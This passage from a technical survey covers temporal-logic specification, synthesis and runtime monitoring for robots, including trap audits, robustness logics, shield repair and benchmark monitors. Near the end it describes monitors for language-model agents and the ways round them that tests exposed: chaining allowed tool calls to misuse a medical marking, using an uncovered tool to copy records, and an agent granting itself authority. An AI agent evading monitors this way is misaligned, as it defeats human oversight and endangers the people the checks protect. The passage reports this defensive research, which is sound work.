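The strategy auditor examines the strategy that slugs returns. This is a finite graph in which the supervisor has already made all its choices, so the arrows leaving a state represent the different outcomes that the environment might report. The auditor first checks that activations and reports follow the rules and that no state lacks a next step. It then looks for traps:

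1. Divide the graph into groups of states that can all reach one another.
2. Mark each group that contains both a cycle and a goal state.
3. Mark every group from which a marked group is reachable.
4. Report any unmarked group that contains a cycle as a trap.

In a finite graph without dead ends, a strategy passes this test exactly when it satisfies AG EF goal, which means the goal is reachable from every state. When this holds, the supervisor can keep reaching the goal, taking another step and reaching it again. Because the graph is finite, some goal state must repeat, which puts it on a cycle, so every state leads to a marked group. If a state can't reach the goal, every path from it eventually enters a cycle that can't reach the goal either, which is a trap.

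Because no LTL formula expresses AG EF goal, the engineer can't add the condition to the GR(1) specification and has to test it separately. The number of graph operations in the test is proportional to the size of the graph, and the longest test in the main experiments took 75 milliseconds, in a run of more than five minutes.

A strategy that passes the audit is a strong cyclic plan, so its success still depends on fairness. Conner and colleagues warn that the auditor accepts a cycle with an exit towards the goal even if the environment always prevents the supervisor from taking that exit.

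The result also applies only to the strategy the auditor examined. With a different variable order, slugs can produce a different strategy for the same specification. When the auditor finds a trap, it doesn't repair the strategy, so the engineer has to change the specification or find another strategy.

Two System-Goal supervisors, one for each encoding, passed the audit and flew on the team's quadcopter, PiHawk. They made more than a dozen flights in all. In several, the tracking system briefly lost the quadcopter's position, and the onboard software aborted the route. Each time, the supervisor logged the failure, landed the quadcopter and disarmed its motors. The flights show that this recovery procedure can work on real hardware, but not how reliable it is, because the team didn't systematically record how many flights succeeded or failed with each supervisor.

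### Supervisors that never block the goal

Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham founded in the 1980s, requires synthesis to keep the goal reachable. An engineer marks the states in which the system has completed a task. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) defines a nonblocking supervisor as one under which the system can reach a marked state from every reachable state. In CTL, this is AG EF marked.

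A supervisor in this theory has less power than Conner and colleagues' supervisors. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, compare it to a parent, who can forbid things but can't make them happen. The supervisor watches the events in a system and decides which to allow next, but it can't forbid some events, called uncontrollable events.

The example is a coffee machine with two permitted recipes: grind once and brew twice, or grind twice and brew three times. The supervisor can't stop a customer from pressing the button, but it can prevent the machine from brewing before grinding or from grinding a third time. After one grinding step, it lets the machine grind again or start brewing, because either choice can still lead to a finished cup. No supervisor could enforce the recipes if it couldn't stop the grinder.

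On the floor plan with the wet epoxy, suppose the marked state is the kitchen. A program can find a nonblocking supervisor by deleting states:

1. Delete every state from which the kitchen is unreachable. This removes the epoxy.
2. Delete every state with an uncontrollable step into a deleted state.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.
4. If the starting state remains, forbid all controllable steps into deleted states. Otherwise, no nonblocking supervisor exists.

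If the robot enters the epoxy only when its software sends it there, the supervisor forbids that one move and allows everything else. If the robot can skid onto the epoxy, step 2 deletes the hall. The robot then can't reach the kitchen from the charger, so the program deletes the charger too and reports that no suitable supervisor exists.

A supervisor could also enforce safety by forbidding everything it can. Ehlers and colleagues point out that this often causes deadlocks, which is one reason they require supervisors to be nonblocking. They also require the supervisor to forbid as little as possible. If any safe, nonblocking supervisor exists, exactly one is at least as permissive as all the others. Reactive synthesis, the game-based approach that includes GR(1), doesn't always have a unique most permissive solution.

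The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the model. Every round of the procedure above except the last deletes at least one state, so there can be at most one more round than there are states. But engineers usually build a model from several interacting parts, and the number of combined states can be the product of the parts' state counts. Ten parts with four states each can have more than a million combined states.

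The basic theory also guarantees less than GR(1) synthesis does, because it only ensures that the robot can always reach the kitchen, without requiring it to go there.

### Controllers that never block the environment

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) keeps the guarantees of GR(1) but prevents the controller from making the assumptions impossible to satisfy. In the paper's example, two robots move around a maze with two rows of three cells, connected only through the middle column. One robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The other belongs to the environment, and the specification assumes that it keeps visiting the other two corners.

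On this problem, slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot met its specification by blocking the second. If the second robot went up through the passage, the first moved into the lower left corner and stayed there forever. If the second robot didn't set off at once, the first parked in the passage. Either way, the second robot could no longer visit both its corners, so the assumption failed and the first robot's specification was satisfied.

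The extra requirement is that every finite prefix of a run under the strategy can be continued so that the environment meets its assumed goals. With a single goal a, this is AG EF a, which isn't a property of single runs, so engineers can't turn it into another GR(1) specification. The requirement is Lamport's machine closure, with the environment's assumptions in place of his fairness condition.

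If GF goal is one of the guarantees, then by Lamport's argument about possibility the strategy satisfies AG EF goal, so it would pass the auditor's test for traps. In the doorway example, the requirement rules out the robot that gives up after one failure, because once it gives up, nothing the environment does can make the assumption true.

A strategy can keep its own goal reachable while blocking one of the environment's goals, so Conner and colleagues don't treat a clean audit as proof that the environment can still meet its assumptions.

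Majumdar and colleagues adapted their algorithm from supervisory control for systems that run forever, and added it to slugs. In the worst case, the number of symbolic steps grows at the same rate as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis. In practice, the new algorithm was slower on larger mazes and produced larger strategies:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Ordinary GR(1) | Non-blocking GR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
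| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every strategy in the middle column parks in the other robot's way instead of doing the task, which explains much of the difference in size. Majumdar and colleagues also tested mazes in which the second robot could jump over the first, which made blocking impossible. In the 3 × 20 maze of this kind, the ordinary algorithm needed 3,926 states and 37 seconds, compared with 6,000 states and 163 seconds for the new one.

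The method requires only that the environment have some way to meet its goals, and the real environment may be unable to use it. For instance, the second robot might have to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can visit the upper right. If the strategy blocks the way back to the charger and leaves only the direct route open, the second robot can't reach its goal, although the model contains a path to it.

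For some specifications, every winning controller blocks the environment. Majumdar and colleagues suggest looking for one that blocks it as little as possible, but they left this problem and the extension to full LTL for future work.

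## Systems that must cope with failures and broken assumptions

An assumption can also fail when the robot has done nothing to break it. Suppose a delivery robot has to stay in a marked lane, and the engineer assumes that its wheels always grip the floor:

G grip → G lane

In other words, if all goes well, the robot succeeds. Robots A and B both slip once, at step 2, and slide out of the lane:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards |
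|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels grip | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A in lane | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B in lane | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Both runs satisfy the formula because the assumption is false. After one slip, B could drive anywhere and still satisfy it. GR(1) synthesis doesn't prevent this either, since its stricter implication requires the safety guarantees to hold only until an assumption fails.

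### Allowing for one more failure

McCabe-Dansted, French and colleagues (2013), in *Specifying Robustness*, extend CTL* to systems in which some steps count as failures, such as a slip or a lost message. Their logic, RoCTL*, adds two main operators:

- O φ ("obligatory") is true in a state if φ holds on every failure-free path from that state.
- ▲ φ ("robustly") is true on a path if φ holds on that path and on every path that branches off from it at some step and has no failures afterwards. The branching step itself may be a failure.

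Every state must have at least one failure-free path, so O always has something to range over. The lane requirement becomes:

O G lane ∧ O▲ FG lane

If nothing goes wrong, the robot never leaves the lane. If it slips once, it eventually returns to the lane and stays there. The formula allows A's run and rules out B's.

McCabe-Dansted, Dixon and colleagues, in *Sublogics of a Branching Time Logic of Robustness*, give the formula for answering every request despite one failure. For a robot that answers calls, it is:

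O▲ G(call → F answer)

Each further ▲ allows one more failure. In an example from *Specifying Robustness*, a cat never eats in two consecutive hours, and its owner should keep the bowl full but may forget to fill it. If the owner forgets once, after a meal, the bowl is empty only during an hour when the cat doesn't eat, so O▲G(feeding → full) is true. But if the cat may eat every other hour, forgetting twice in a row can leave the bowl empty at mealtime, so O▲▲G(feeding → full) is false.

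The order of the operators also matters. Suppose a battery can power a robot for one step after a fuse blows, and let φ mean that the robot has power now and at the next step. The formula OG▲φ is true, because whenever the fuse blows, the robot still has power for the next step. The formula O▲Gφ is false, because it requires the power to last forever after the fuse blows.

RoCTL* also suits the requirement "reach the goal or be rescued":

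O F goal ∧ O▲ F(goal ∨ rescued)

If skidding counts as a failure but driving onto the epoxy on purpose doesn't, a robot that deliberately gets stuck so that it will be rescued violates the first half. A robot that skids can still satisfy the second half by being rescued. Deontic logicians, who study obligation, call rules like the second half contrary-to-duty obligations because they specify what should happen after a duty is violated.

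### What LTL and CTL* can express about failures

The formula for answering calls doesn't actually need a branching-time logic if the model labels failures. Let fault be true in a state if a failure has just led there. In front of an LTL formula, O▲ covers exactly the paths with at most one failure, so LTL can express the requirement as:

XG(fault → XG ¬fault) → G(call → F answer)

LTL falls short when a requirement depends on what a failure could cause. RoCTL* has another operator for this, △ ("prone"). △φ is true on a path if φ holds on that path or on at least one of the branching paths that ▲ considers. The formula O(△F crash → F warn) requires the robot to give a warning, on every failure-free path, if a single failure could lead to a crash. In these three systems, the robot takes one step and then stays where it is forever:

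| System | Possible first steps | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | work | Yes |
| 2 | warn; crash (a failure) | Yes |
| 3 | work; warn; crash (a failure) | No |

System 3 violates the requirement because the robot may work without warning anyone, even though a failure could have led to a crash. But every run of system 3 is also a run of system 1 or system 2, so any LTL formula that is true of both those systems is also true of system 3. Therefore, no LTL formula expresses the requirement.

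McCabe-Dansted and colleagues proved that every RoCTL* formula has an equivalent in CTL*, so existing CTL* model checkers can handle RoCTL* formulas once they are translated. In the worst case, though, each nested ▲ adds roughly one more exponential to the length of the translated formula, which can grow from 2ⁿ to 2^(2ⁿ) and beyond. They also proved that no translation into CTL* can avoid this growth.

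Restricted versions of the logic are much easier to handle. In *Resolution for a Temporal Logic of Robustness (Extended Version)*, Dixon and McCabe-Dansted translate a CTL-like version without the operators ▲ and △ into CTL, and the formulas grow only linearly.

RoCTL* counts failures but doesn't model their probabilities. Any chain of ▲ operators allows only a fixed number of failures, so it doesn't cover a robot that slips once an hour forever.

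### Grading violations

Robust LTL (rLTL) sets no limit on the number of failures. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, wanted a small violation of the assumptions to cause at most a small violation of the guarantees. They kept LTL's syntax, apart from dots that mark the operators, but replaced "true" and "false" with five truth values. The value of G p consists of four digits, which are the ordinary truth values of G p, FG p, GF p and F p:

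| When p holds | G p | FG p | GF p | F p | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1111 |
| at all but finitely many steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0111 |
| infinitely often, but also fails infinitely often | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0011 |
| at only finitely many steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0001 |
| never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0000 |

Only 1111 counts as true. The other values are degrees of falsehood, from the mildest violation to the worst.

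An implication has the value 1111 if its second half has at least as high a value as its first half. Otherwise it has the value of its second half. On both robots' runs, G grip is 0111 because the wheels slipped once. For A, G lane is also 0111, so G grip → G lane is 1111. B is in its lane for only three steps, so for B both G lane and the implication are 0001.

For this specification, the value 1111 amounts to four LTL requirements:

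- G grip → G lane
- FG grip → FG lane
- GF grip → GF lane
- F grip → F lane

Tabuada and Neider proved that rLTL can express exactly what LTL can, so it cannot express properties such as AG EF goal either. Its advantage is that the engineer writes one formula instead of several. Checking still takes time exponential in the length of the formula, but the bound on the automaton's size grows as a power of 5 instead of 2.

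The grades are coarse, so one slip and a million slips both give 0111. The guarantee is graded just as coarsely, which can be dangerous. Suppose the specification is G grip → G ¬collision, and the robot slips once and then has fifty collisions. Both sides of the implication have the value 0111, so the implication itself has the value 1111. An engineer who wants no collisions even after a slip must also require G ¬collision without the assumption.

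For G(call → F answer), the lower grades are familiar fairness conditions. A run with the value 0111 leaves some call unanswered but satisfies strong fairness, which means that if calls keep coming, answers keep coming too. A value of 0011 guarantees only weak fairness, which means that answers keep coming if there is a call at every step from some point on. A value of 0001 guarantees only that at least one answer comes if there is a call at every step.

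A case study in *Being correct is not enough* (2021) shows how graded truth values can expose a bug. A system had a faulty sensor, and its environment broke the assumption, but only finitely often. Under LTL the specification was true simply because the assumption had failed. The rLTL model checker Evrostos returned 0011, because the system kept violating its guarantee even after the environment had stopped breaking the assumption.

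*Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) uses rLTL to build controllers that adapt to the environment while they run. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) extends rLTL's five truth values to branching time. Robust CTL is more expressive than CTL, but robust CTL* and CTL* are equally expressive.

### A submarine that runs short of oxygen

With rLTL, the engineer decides in advance how far a guarantee may weaken. Another approach is to rewrite the specification when an assumption fails. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) tests this in the Atari game Seaquest, where an agent steers a submarine and learns from rewards by trial and error. A shield between the agent and the game replaces any action that would make the guarantees impossible to keep.

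The submarine must never run out of oxygen, and whenever a diver appears at one of four depths, it must eventually go there:

G ¬(oxygen = 0)

G(diverᵢ → F(depth = i))

To fit GR(1), the full specification replaces the rescue formula with the goal GF rescuedᵢ, where the flag rescuedᵢ can't be true while a diver is waiting at depth i.

The specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step under water. This was true during training. For the test, the team changed the game so that the rate doubles when 48 of the tank's 64 units are left. A monitor notices the change, and the repair goes as follows:

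1. The program removes the assumption that the rate stays normal at this oxygen level.
2. It checks whether the remaining specification is realizable, and finds that it isn't.
3. It drops the goals GF rescued₃ and GF rescued₄, which cover the two deepest places. The specification is now realizable.
4. It builds a new shield, which still protects the oxygen supply.

A learning program proposes each change, and a GR(1) synthesis tool checks it. If the specification is unrealizable, the tool supplies a counterstrategy, which helps the learning program choose what to weaken.

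The numbers in the model explain why these two goals had to go. The submarine moves four units of depth per step, and the specification assumes that the faster rate, once it starts, never stops. A return trip from the surface then needs this much oxygen:

| Diver's depth | Steps under water | Oxygen at the normal rate | Oxygen at the faster rate | Goal after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11 | 11 | 22 | kept |
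| 44 | 21 | 21 | 42 | kept |
| 68 | 33 | 33 | 66 | dropped |
| 92 | 45 | 45 | 90 | dropped |

The team trained each kind of agent five times. All the agents in this table use the PPO learning algorithm except the last two, which have no shield and instead learn under a constraint on unsafe behaviour.

| Agent | Success in training | Success in the test | Reward in training | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
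| No shield | 19% | 0% | 142 | 0 |
| Simple shield that considers only the oxygen level | 100% | 1% | 377 | 0.2 |
| Original shield, never repaired | 100% | 0% | 224 | 0 |
| Shield repaired in advance | 100% | 100% | 262 | 76 |
| Shield repaired during the run | 100% | 100% | 225 | 59 |
| CPO | 100% | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100% | 100% | 20 | 22 |

The repaired shields kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, and the agents using them earned more than the two cautious agents. The difference between 76 and 59 is within the margin of error.

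"Success" here means only that the oxygen never ran out. The shield keeps the remaining rescues achievable but doesn't force the agent to carry them out, so the 100% figures don't measure how many divers the submarine reached.

The timing of the change also made the test easier. With 48 units left, the submarine can be at most 17 moves below the surface, so it needs at most 34 units to get back. If the rate had doubled with 20 units left, the submarine could have been 19 moves down and needed 38 units, in which case no shield could have saved it.

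Deciding which guarantee to weaken can require judging what is dangerous. In the team's other experiment, a mine pump has to run when the water is high, G(high → X pump), and stay off when there is methane, G(methane → X ¬pump). The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the pump cannot meet both guarantees. Running it in methane could cause an explosion, so the repair weakens the first guarantee to G((high ∧ ¬methane) → X pump). The shield repaired during the run met the new specification in every test, while a fixed controller built from the original specification never did.

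An extended version also requires the pump to clear high water eventually. This is realizable only if the methane repeatedly clears for at least two steps at a time, GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane). Since this is a liveness assumption, the monitor can only warn that the methane hasn't cleared for a long time.

### Finding new skills

The submarine stays safe because the repair removes part of the task. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, keep the whole task and look for new skills that make it achievable again.

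They used a wheeled robot with an arm, the Hello Robot Stretch. It has to take a cup to a loading table when the cup is empty and to an assembly table when it is full:

GF(empty → cupAtLoading) ∧ GF(¬empty → cupAtAssembly)

After every step, a monitor checks the assumptions about what can happen next. If an assumption G ψ has failed, the program replaces it with G(ψ ∨ observed), where "observed" describes the step that just occurred. If the specification is still realizable, the robot continues with a new controller. Otherwise, the program randomly alters the start and end conditions of existing skills until it finds skills that make the task achievable. A motion planner then turns these new skills into movements.

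In one run, the robot recovered from three violations:

| Violation | New skills | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| A stone moved to the spot where the robot was about to put a block | put the block where the stone had been | 16 s |
| The cup became empty on the way to the assembly area, which empty cups may not enter | drive back to the loading area | 10.7 s |
| A cone moved into the robot's path | drive around it, in both directions | 95 s |

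This demonstration shows the method can work on a real robot, but one run isn't enough to estimate its success rate. Some violations also can't be repaired. If an obstacle enters an aisle while the robot is there, the robot has broken its rule against sharing a region with an obstacle, and no new skill can undo that.

Random search becomes too slow in larger workspaces. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, to propose the new skills. The program gives the model a plain-English description of the workspace and the robot's normal behaviour, along with the violation. A synthesis tool then checks whether the proposed skills make the specification realizable, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the language model being right. If the skills fail the check, the program reports which safety rule they break or which goal remains out of reach,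 and the model tries again, up to five times.

The team tested 12 violations in four workspaces, including an apartment where a robot does laundry and an emergency room that a swarm of robots patrols. They ran each version of the system three times per violation:

| Version | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full system | 35 of 36 (97%) |
| Without feedback from the checks | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| Without plain-English descriptions | 20 of 36 (56%) |

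In the small factory workspace, the 2024 method took 144 seconds on average and the new one took 92. In the three larger workspaces, the 2024 method never finished within its limit of 3,000 seconds. When the team removed the limit for one violation, it ran for about five hours, then used up the computer's memory and crashed it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the language model ran on heavily optimised graphics processors and the older program ran on an ordinary processor.

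A run counted as successful if the synthesis tool accepted the new skills. This shows that the skills solve the problem in the model, but not that a robot can carry them out. The 2024 work had already identified this limit of the approach, noting that a new skill that sends a robot through a walkway may fail too if the robot can't reliably locate itself there.

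## Robot arms judged from finished recordings

A synthesis tool can accept a skill that the robot then carries out badly. Engineers can check how the robot behaves by recording its runs and testing the recordings against temporal formulas. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that does this for simulated robot arms. Most tests of robot arms record only whether the task succeeded, so an arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the right cupboard still passes.

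SafeManip has eight safety categories:

| Category | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Collision and contact | don't strike other objects |
| Grasp stability | hold an object steadily until releasing it |
| Release stability | a released object comes to rest without falling or spilling |
| Cross-contamination | after touching raw food, touch nothing clean until washed |
| Action onset | don't put a pan on an occupied burner |
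| Mechanism | if a door hits something while closing, back off |
| Containment | poured water ends up in the cup |
| Enclosure and access | reach into a drawer only when it is fully open |

The first three categories have these template formulas:

- G ¬(collision ∨ badContact)
- G(grasped → (steady U released))
- G(released → F settled)

### LTL on a run that ends

LTL normally describes infinite runs, but a recording has a last frame. Huang and colleagues therefore use LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs. F φ means that φ holds in at least one frame from the current one to the last, and G φ means that φ holds in all of them. X φ is false in the last frame because there is no next frame.

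Some formulas change meaning on finite runs. GF kitchen normally requires a robot to keep returning to the kitchen, but in LTLf it is true exactly when the robot is in the kitchen in the last frame, since F kitchen has to hold there too. FG kitchen is true in the same case, so the two formulas no longer distinguish patrolling from settling down.

The templates run into two problems on real recordings. The first is that G(released → F settled) can be refuted only at the last frame, because until then the object may still come to rest. No frames are then left in which to see whether the robot recovers. Huang and colleagues replace F settled with a version that has a time limit:

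¬timeout U settled

The proposition timeout becomes true after 100 frames, which is 5 seconds at 20 frames per second.

The second problem is that p U q requires q to happen. If a recording ends while the arm is still holding a cup correctly, the grasp template counts this as a violation because the arm never released the cup. The remedy is weak until, which also accepts a run on which p holds to the end:

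(p U q) ∨ G p

### A dropped cup, frame by frame

The software doesn't run the ten templates as they stand. It runs 20 more detailed formulas, three of which apply when an arm drops a cup. With shorter names for the propositions, they are:

1. G(grasped → ((steady U ¬holding) ∨ G steady))
2. G(dropped → (released ∨ (¬leftGripper U grasped)))
3. G(dropped → (¬timeout U settled)), leaving out an exception for objects that the gripper catches again

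*Holding* is the raw signal that the fingers have hold of the cup, and *grasped* follows it five frames later, so a one-frame flicker doesn't count. *Dropped* is true in the frame where *grasped* turns false. *Released* is also true in that frame if the gripper is opening or something already supports the cup.

Suppose the cup slips out of a closed gripper half a metre above the counter:

| Frame | What happens | Result |
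|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | the open gripper approaches | no formula is waiting for anything |
| 10 | the fingers close on the cup; holding becomes true | none yet |
| 15 | grasped becomes true | formula 1 starts to wait |
| 16–39 | the arm lifts the cup, which moves with the gripper | formula 1 is still waiting |
| 40 | the cup slips out; holding becomes false | formula 1 is met, since the cup was steady until then |
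| 45 | grasped becomes false and dropped becomes true while the cup is in mid-air | formula 2 is violated; formula 3 starts to wait |
| 90 | the cup comes to rest on the counter | formula 3 is met, 55 frames before its deadline |

Formula 2 catches the accident because it tests whether the end of the grasp was a release at all. However, a cup falls 20 cm in about a fifth of a second, or four frames. Because of the five-frame delay, a cup dropped from that height could, by these definitions, already be standing on the counter at frame 45, and the monitor would count it as released.

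After a violation, an ordinary monitor for formula 2 would report "violated" for the rest of the recording. SafeManip pairs each formula with a recovery condition and restarts the monitor when that condition is met, so it can count repeated violations and measure how long each lasts.

### How often the robots broke the rules

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. Five of them (π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.5, GR00T N1.6 and RLDX-1) ran in two simulators, RoboCasa365 and LIBERO. OpenVLA and Cosmos Policy ran only in LIBERO.

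| | RoboCasa365 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 kitchen tasks | 40 tabletop tasks |
| Recorded runs per policy | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Runs with at least one violation, by policy | 29–42% | 3–27% |
| Individual checks violated, all policies | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| Individual checks violated, human operators | 0.73% | 0.10% |

In RoboCasa365, the share of runs with a violation rose from 12% on the simplest tasks to 60% on the longest. Successful runs also contained violations, and when arms served food on plates, successful runs had more violations per opportunity than the average run, about 0.10 compared with 0.06. An opportunity is an event that activates a requirement, such as the start of a grasp.

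Counting per opportunity gives a policy no credit for requirements that never applied. For example, six of the 20 formulas never apply in LIBERO, which has no taps or raw food.

The team concludes that more capable policies aren't necessarily safer, and that on complex tasks they can be the least safe. The evidence for the claim about complex tasks comes from five policies in RoboCasa365, where the correlation between success and violations per opportunity (+0.66) isn't statistically significant. In LIBERO, the more successful policies were clearly safer (correlation −0.99). A comparison of three versions of GR00T N1.5 better supports the claim that more capable policies aren't necessarily safer. Different training raised the success rate from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055.

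Some violations come from the tasks themselves. RoboCasa365 has no washing action, so an arm that has handled raw food as instructed can never become clean. If it then touches a clean object for more than a second, that counts as a violation.

A person reviewed all 81 violations that the monitors reported in the human operators' recordings and agreed with every one. The reviewer also confirmed 19 reports that a requirement had been met, which is too few to show how many violations the monitors miss. The monitors read exact positions and contacts from the simulator, but software on a real arm would have to estimate these from sensors that can be wrong.

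### What a monitor can conclude from one run

A recording often ends only because someone stopped it. If the cup recording had stopped at frame 80, formula 3 would have been false under LTLf, although the cup came to rest ten frames later. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) warns that users can't trust verdicts that may flip when another event arrives.

In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) recommend treating such a recording as the beginning of an infinite run. They use a three-valued version of LTL, in which a formula is true after a finite beginning if every infinite continuation satisfies it, false if none does, and "?" otherwise. Once a monitor reaches true or false, no later event can change the verdict.

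| Formula | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬collision | No | Yes, at the first collision |
| F goal | Yes, on arrival | No |
| ¬epoxy U kitchen | Yes, on reaching the kitchen | Yes, if the robot enters the epoxy first |
| GF goal | No | No |
| G(call → F answer) | No | No |

The last formula is among the most common in robotics, but a monitor for it can only report "?", because the robot might still answer any unanswered call, and might ignore the next call even if it has answered every one so far.

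Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a formula monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. Monitorability is itself a possibility property, AG EF verdict, and Bollig shows how a program can decide whether a formula has it by searching a graph.

The table assumes that the monitor has no model of the robot and must treat any continuation as possible. A monitor with a model can conclude more. For example, on the floor plan with the wet epoxy, a monitor that has the map can declare F kitchen violated as soon as the robot gets stuck.

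A single run reveals even less about AG EF goal, the requirement that the goal always stay reachable. If the robot reaches the goal, the recording shows that the goal was reachable from every state along the way, but it doesn't show whether the goal is reachable from states the robot never entered.

More runs help with some branching-time requirements. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) gives the example of a server that, in its starting state, must not be able both to receive a query and to close the connection. One run that begins with a query and another that begins with a closure together show a violation, because both start in the same state. Neither run is enough alone. This comparison can fail later in the runs, because two runs with the same history may have reached different states, like the two corridor states that differ only in whether the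 door has jammed.

For AG EF goal, extra runs can add to the states from which the robot is known to have reached the goal, but no number of failed runs can show that the goal was out of reach. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) merge sampled runs of household robots into a tree and check CTL formulas on it. If EF goal is false somewhere in the tree, the sampling may have missed a branch that reaches the goal. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee. To settle whether AG EF goal holds, an engineer needs a model that includes the steps the robot could have taken but didn't.

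### Deadlines and distances

G(stuck → F help) has the same form as the formula for answering calls, so no monitor can refute it. With a deadline, it becomes refutable. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals to LTL's operators, so "help arrives within 300 seconds of getting stuck" is:

G(stuck → F[0,300] help)

In plain LTL at 20 frames per second, the same requirement would need 6,000 nested X operators, and the engineer would have to rewrite it if the frame rate changed. SafeManip's timeout proposition serves the same purpose as an MTL interval, but a separate program has to do the counting.

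Signal temporal logic (STL) also has time intervals, and it replaces atomic propositions with conditions on measurements, such as "the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 m is at least zero". A run can then pass or fail by a margin, which Tumova and colleagues define as follows:

- The margin of a condition μ ≥ 0 is the value of μ.
- The margin of ¬φ is minus the margin of φ.
- The margin of φ ∧ ψ is the smaller of the two margins.
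- The margin of G φ is the smallest margin of φ during the interval, and that of F φ is the largest.

A positive margin means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it violates it. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 m from people and get within 0.3 m of its charger in 40 seconds:

G(person − 0.5 ≥ 0) ∧ F[0,40](0.3 − charger ≥ 0)

Here person and charger are distances in metres. In this example, measurements every ten seconds give:

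| Time (s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 (smallest) |
| 0.3 − charger | −7.7 | −5.7 | −3.7 | −1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 (largest) |

The run passes with a margin of 0.1 m, the smaller of the two. If the robot's closest distance to a person had been 0.4 m, the margin would have been −0.1 m.

The margin of a G formula depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that comes too close once scores the same as one that stays that close all day. The margin also measures distance, not time. If "help" means that a rescuer is within 2 m, a rescuer who stops half a metre away gives F[0,300] help a margin of 1.5 m, whether the journey took 10 seconds or 299. A separate measure, temporal robustness, is how much delay a run could tolerate.

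STL's precision makes verification and synthesis harder. Tumova and colleagues note that both are generally undecidable for STL, whereas methods for MTL can still use discrete graphs and games.

### Monitors for agents driven by language models

Software agents also leave recordings, in the form of their tool calls. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) monitors simulated agents that plan medical evacuations and military supply runs. In one example, an agent gets permission to fly a helicopter under the protective medical marking, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo list and sends the helicopter across. Together these calls misuse the marking, even though each is allowed on its own.

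Three monitors check each call. One covers where aircraft and records can go, another covers what must happen before the call, and the third covers the text of a document. They first try the call on a copy of the simulated world, so they can block it before it takes effect.

| Monitors in use | Attacks that succeeded, out of nine |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Any one | 7 |
| Best pair | 3 |
| All three, blocking suspected violations too | 0 |

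The team designed both the attacks and the monitors, so these results may overstate how well the monitors work. In a larger test with a scripted planner, violations fell from 77% of 400 episodes to none, while the share of patient records delivered fell from 100% to 85%. In the missed deliveries, no permitted destination was reachable. Blocking can reduce task success far more. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings.

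The tests also exposed ways around the monitors. An agent could use a tool that the monitors didn't cover to copy a record to a forbidden computer, or it could grant itself the authority it needed. The team fixed both faults.

One requirement is that no patient record may be on a forbidden computer or able to reach one through open channels. Kekatos and colleagues argue that no formula of metric first-order temporal logic expresses this for networks of every size. This logic extends MTL with variables, so a formula can refer to "some computer z". A direct channel from a to b is open(a, b), and a route of two channels is ∃z(open(a, z) ∧ open(z, b)). Longer routes need longer formulas, and by a standard theorem, no single first-order formula covers routes of every length. The temporal operators don't help because they range over moments in time, not channels in the network.

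The result doesn't hold for networks with a known maximum size, where a long enough formula works. It also doesn't apply to logics that can define reachability by repetition. LTL's inability to express AG EF goal is more basic, since it appears even in a system with two states. The practical remedy is similar, however. A program searches the graph first and the monitor uses the answer, as with the canReach label.

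These monitors never have to report "?" while a future event is pending, because every requirement concerns the present or the past. One example is "launch for an urgent casualty only if the casualty was reported within the last hour". A monitor can decide that at the moment of launch, but an agent that never launches the helicopter also satisfies it. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't currently express the requirement that the casualty reach a surgical facility.

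## Tasks that depend on what the robot can sense

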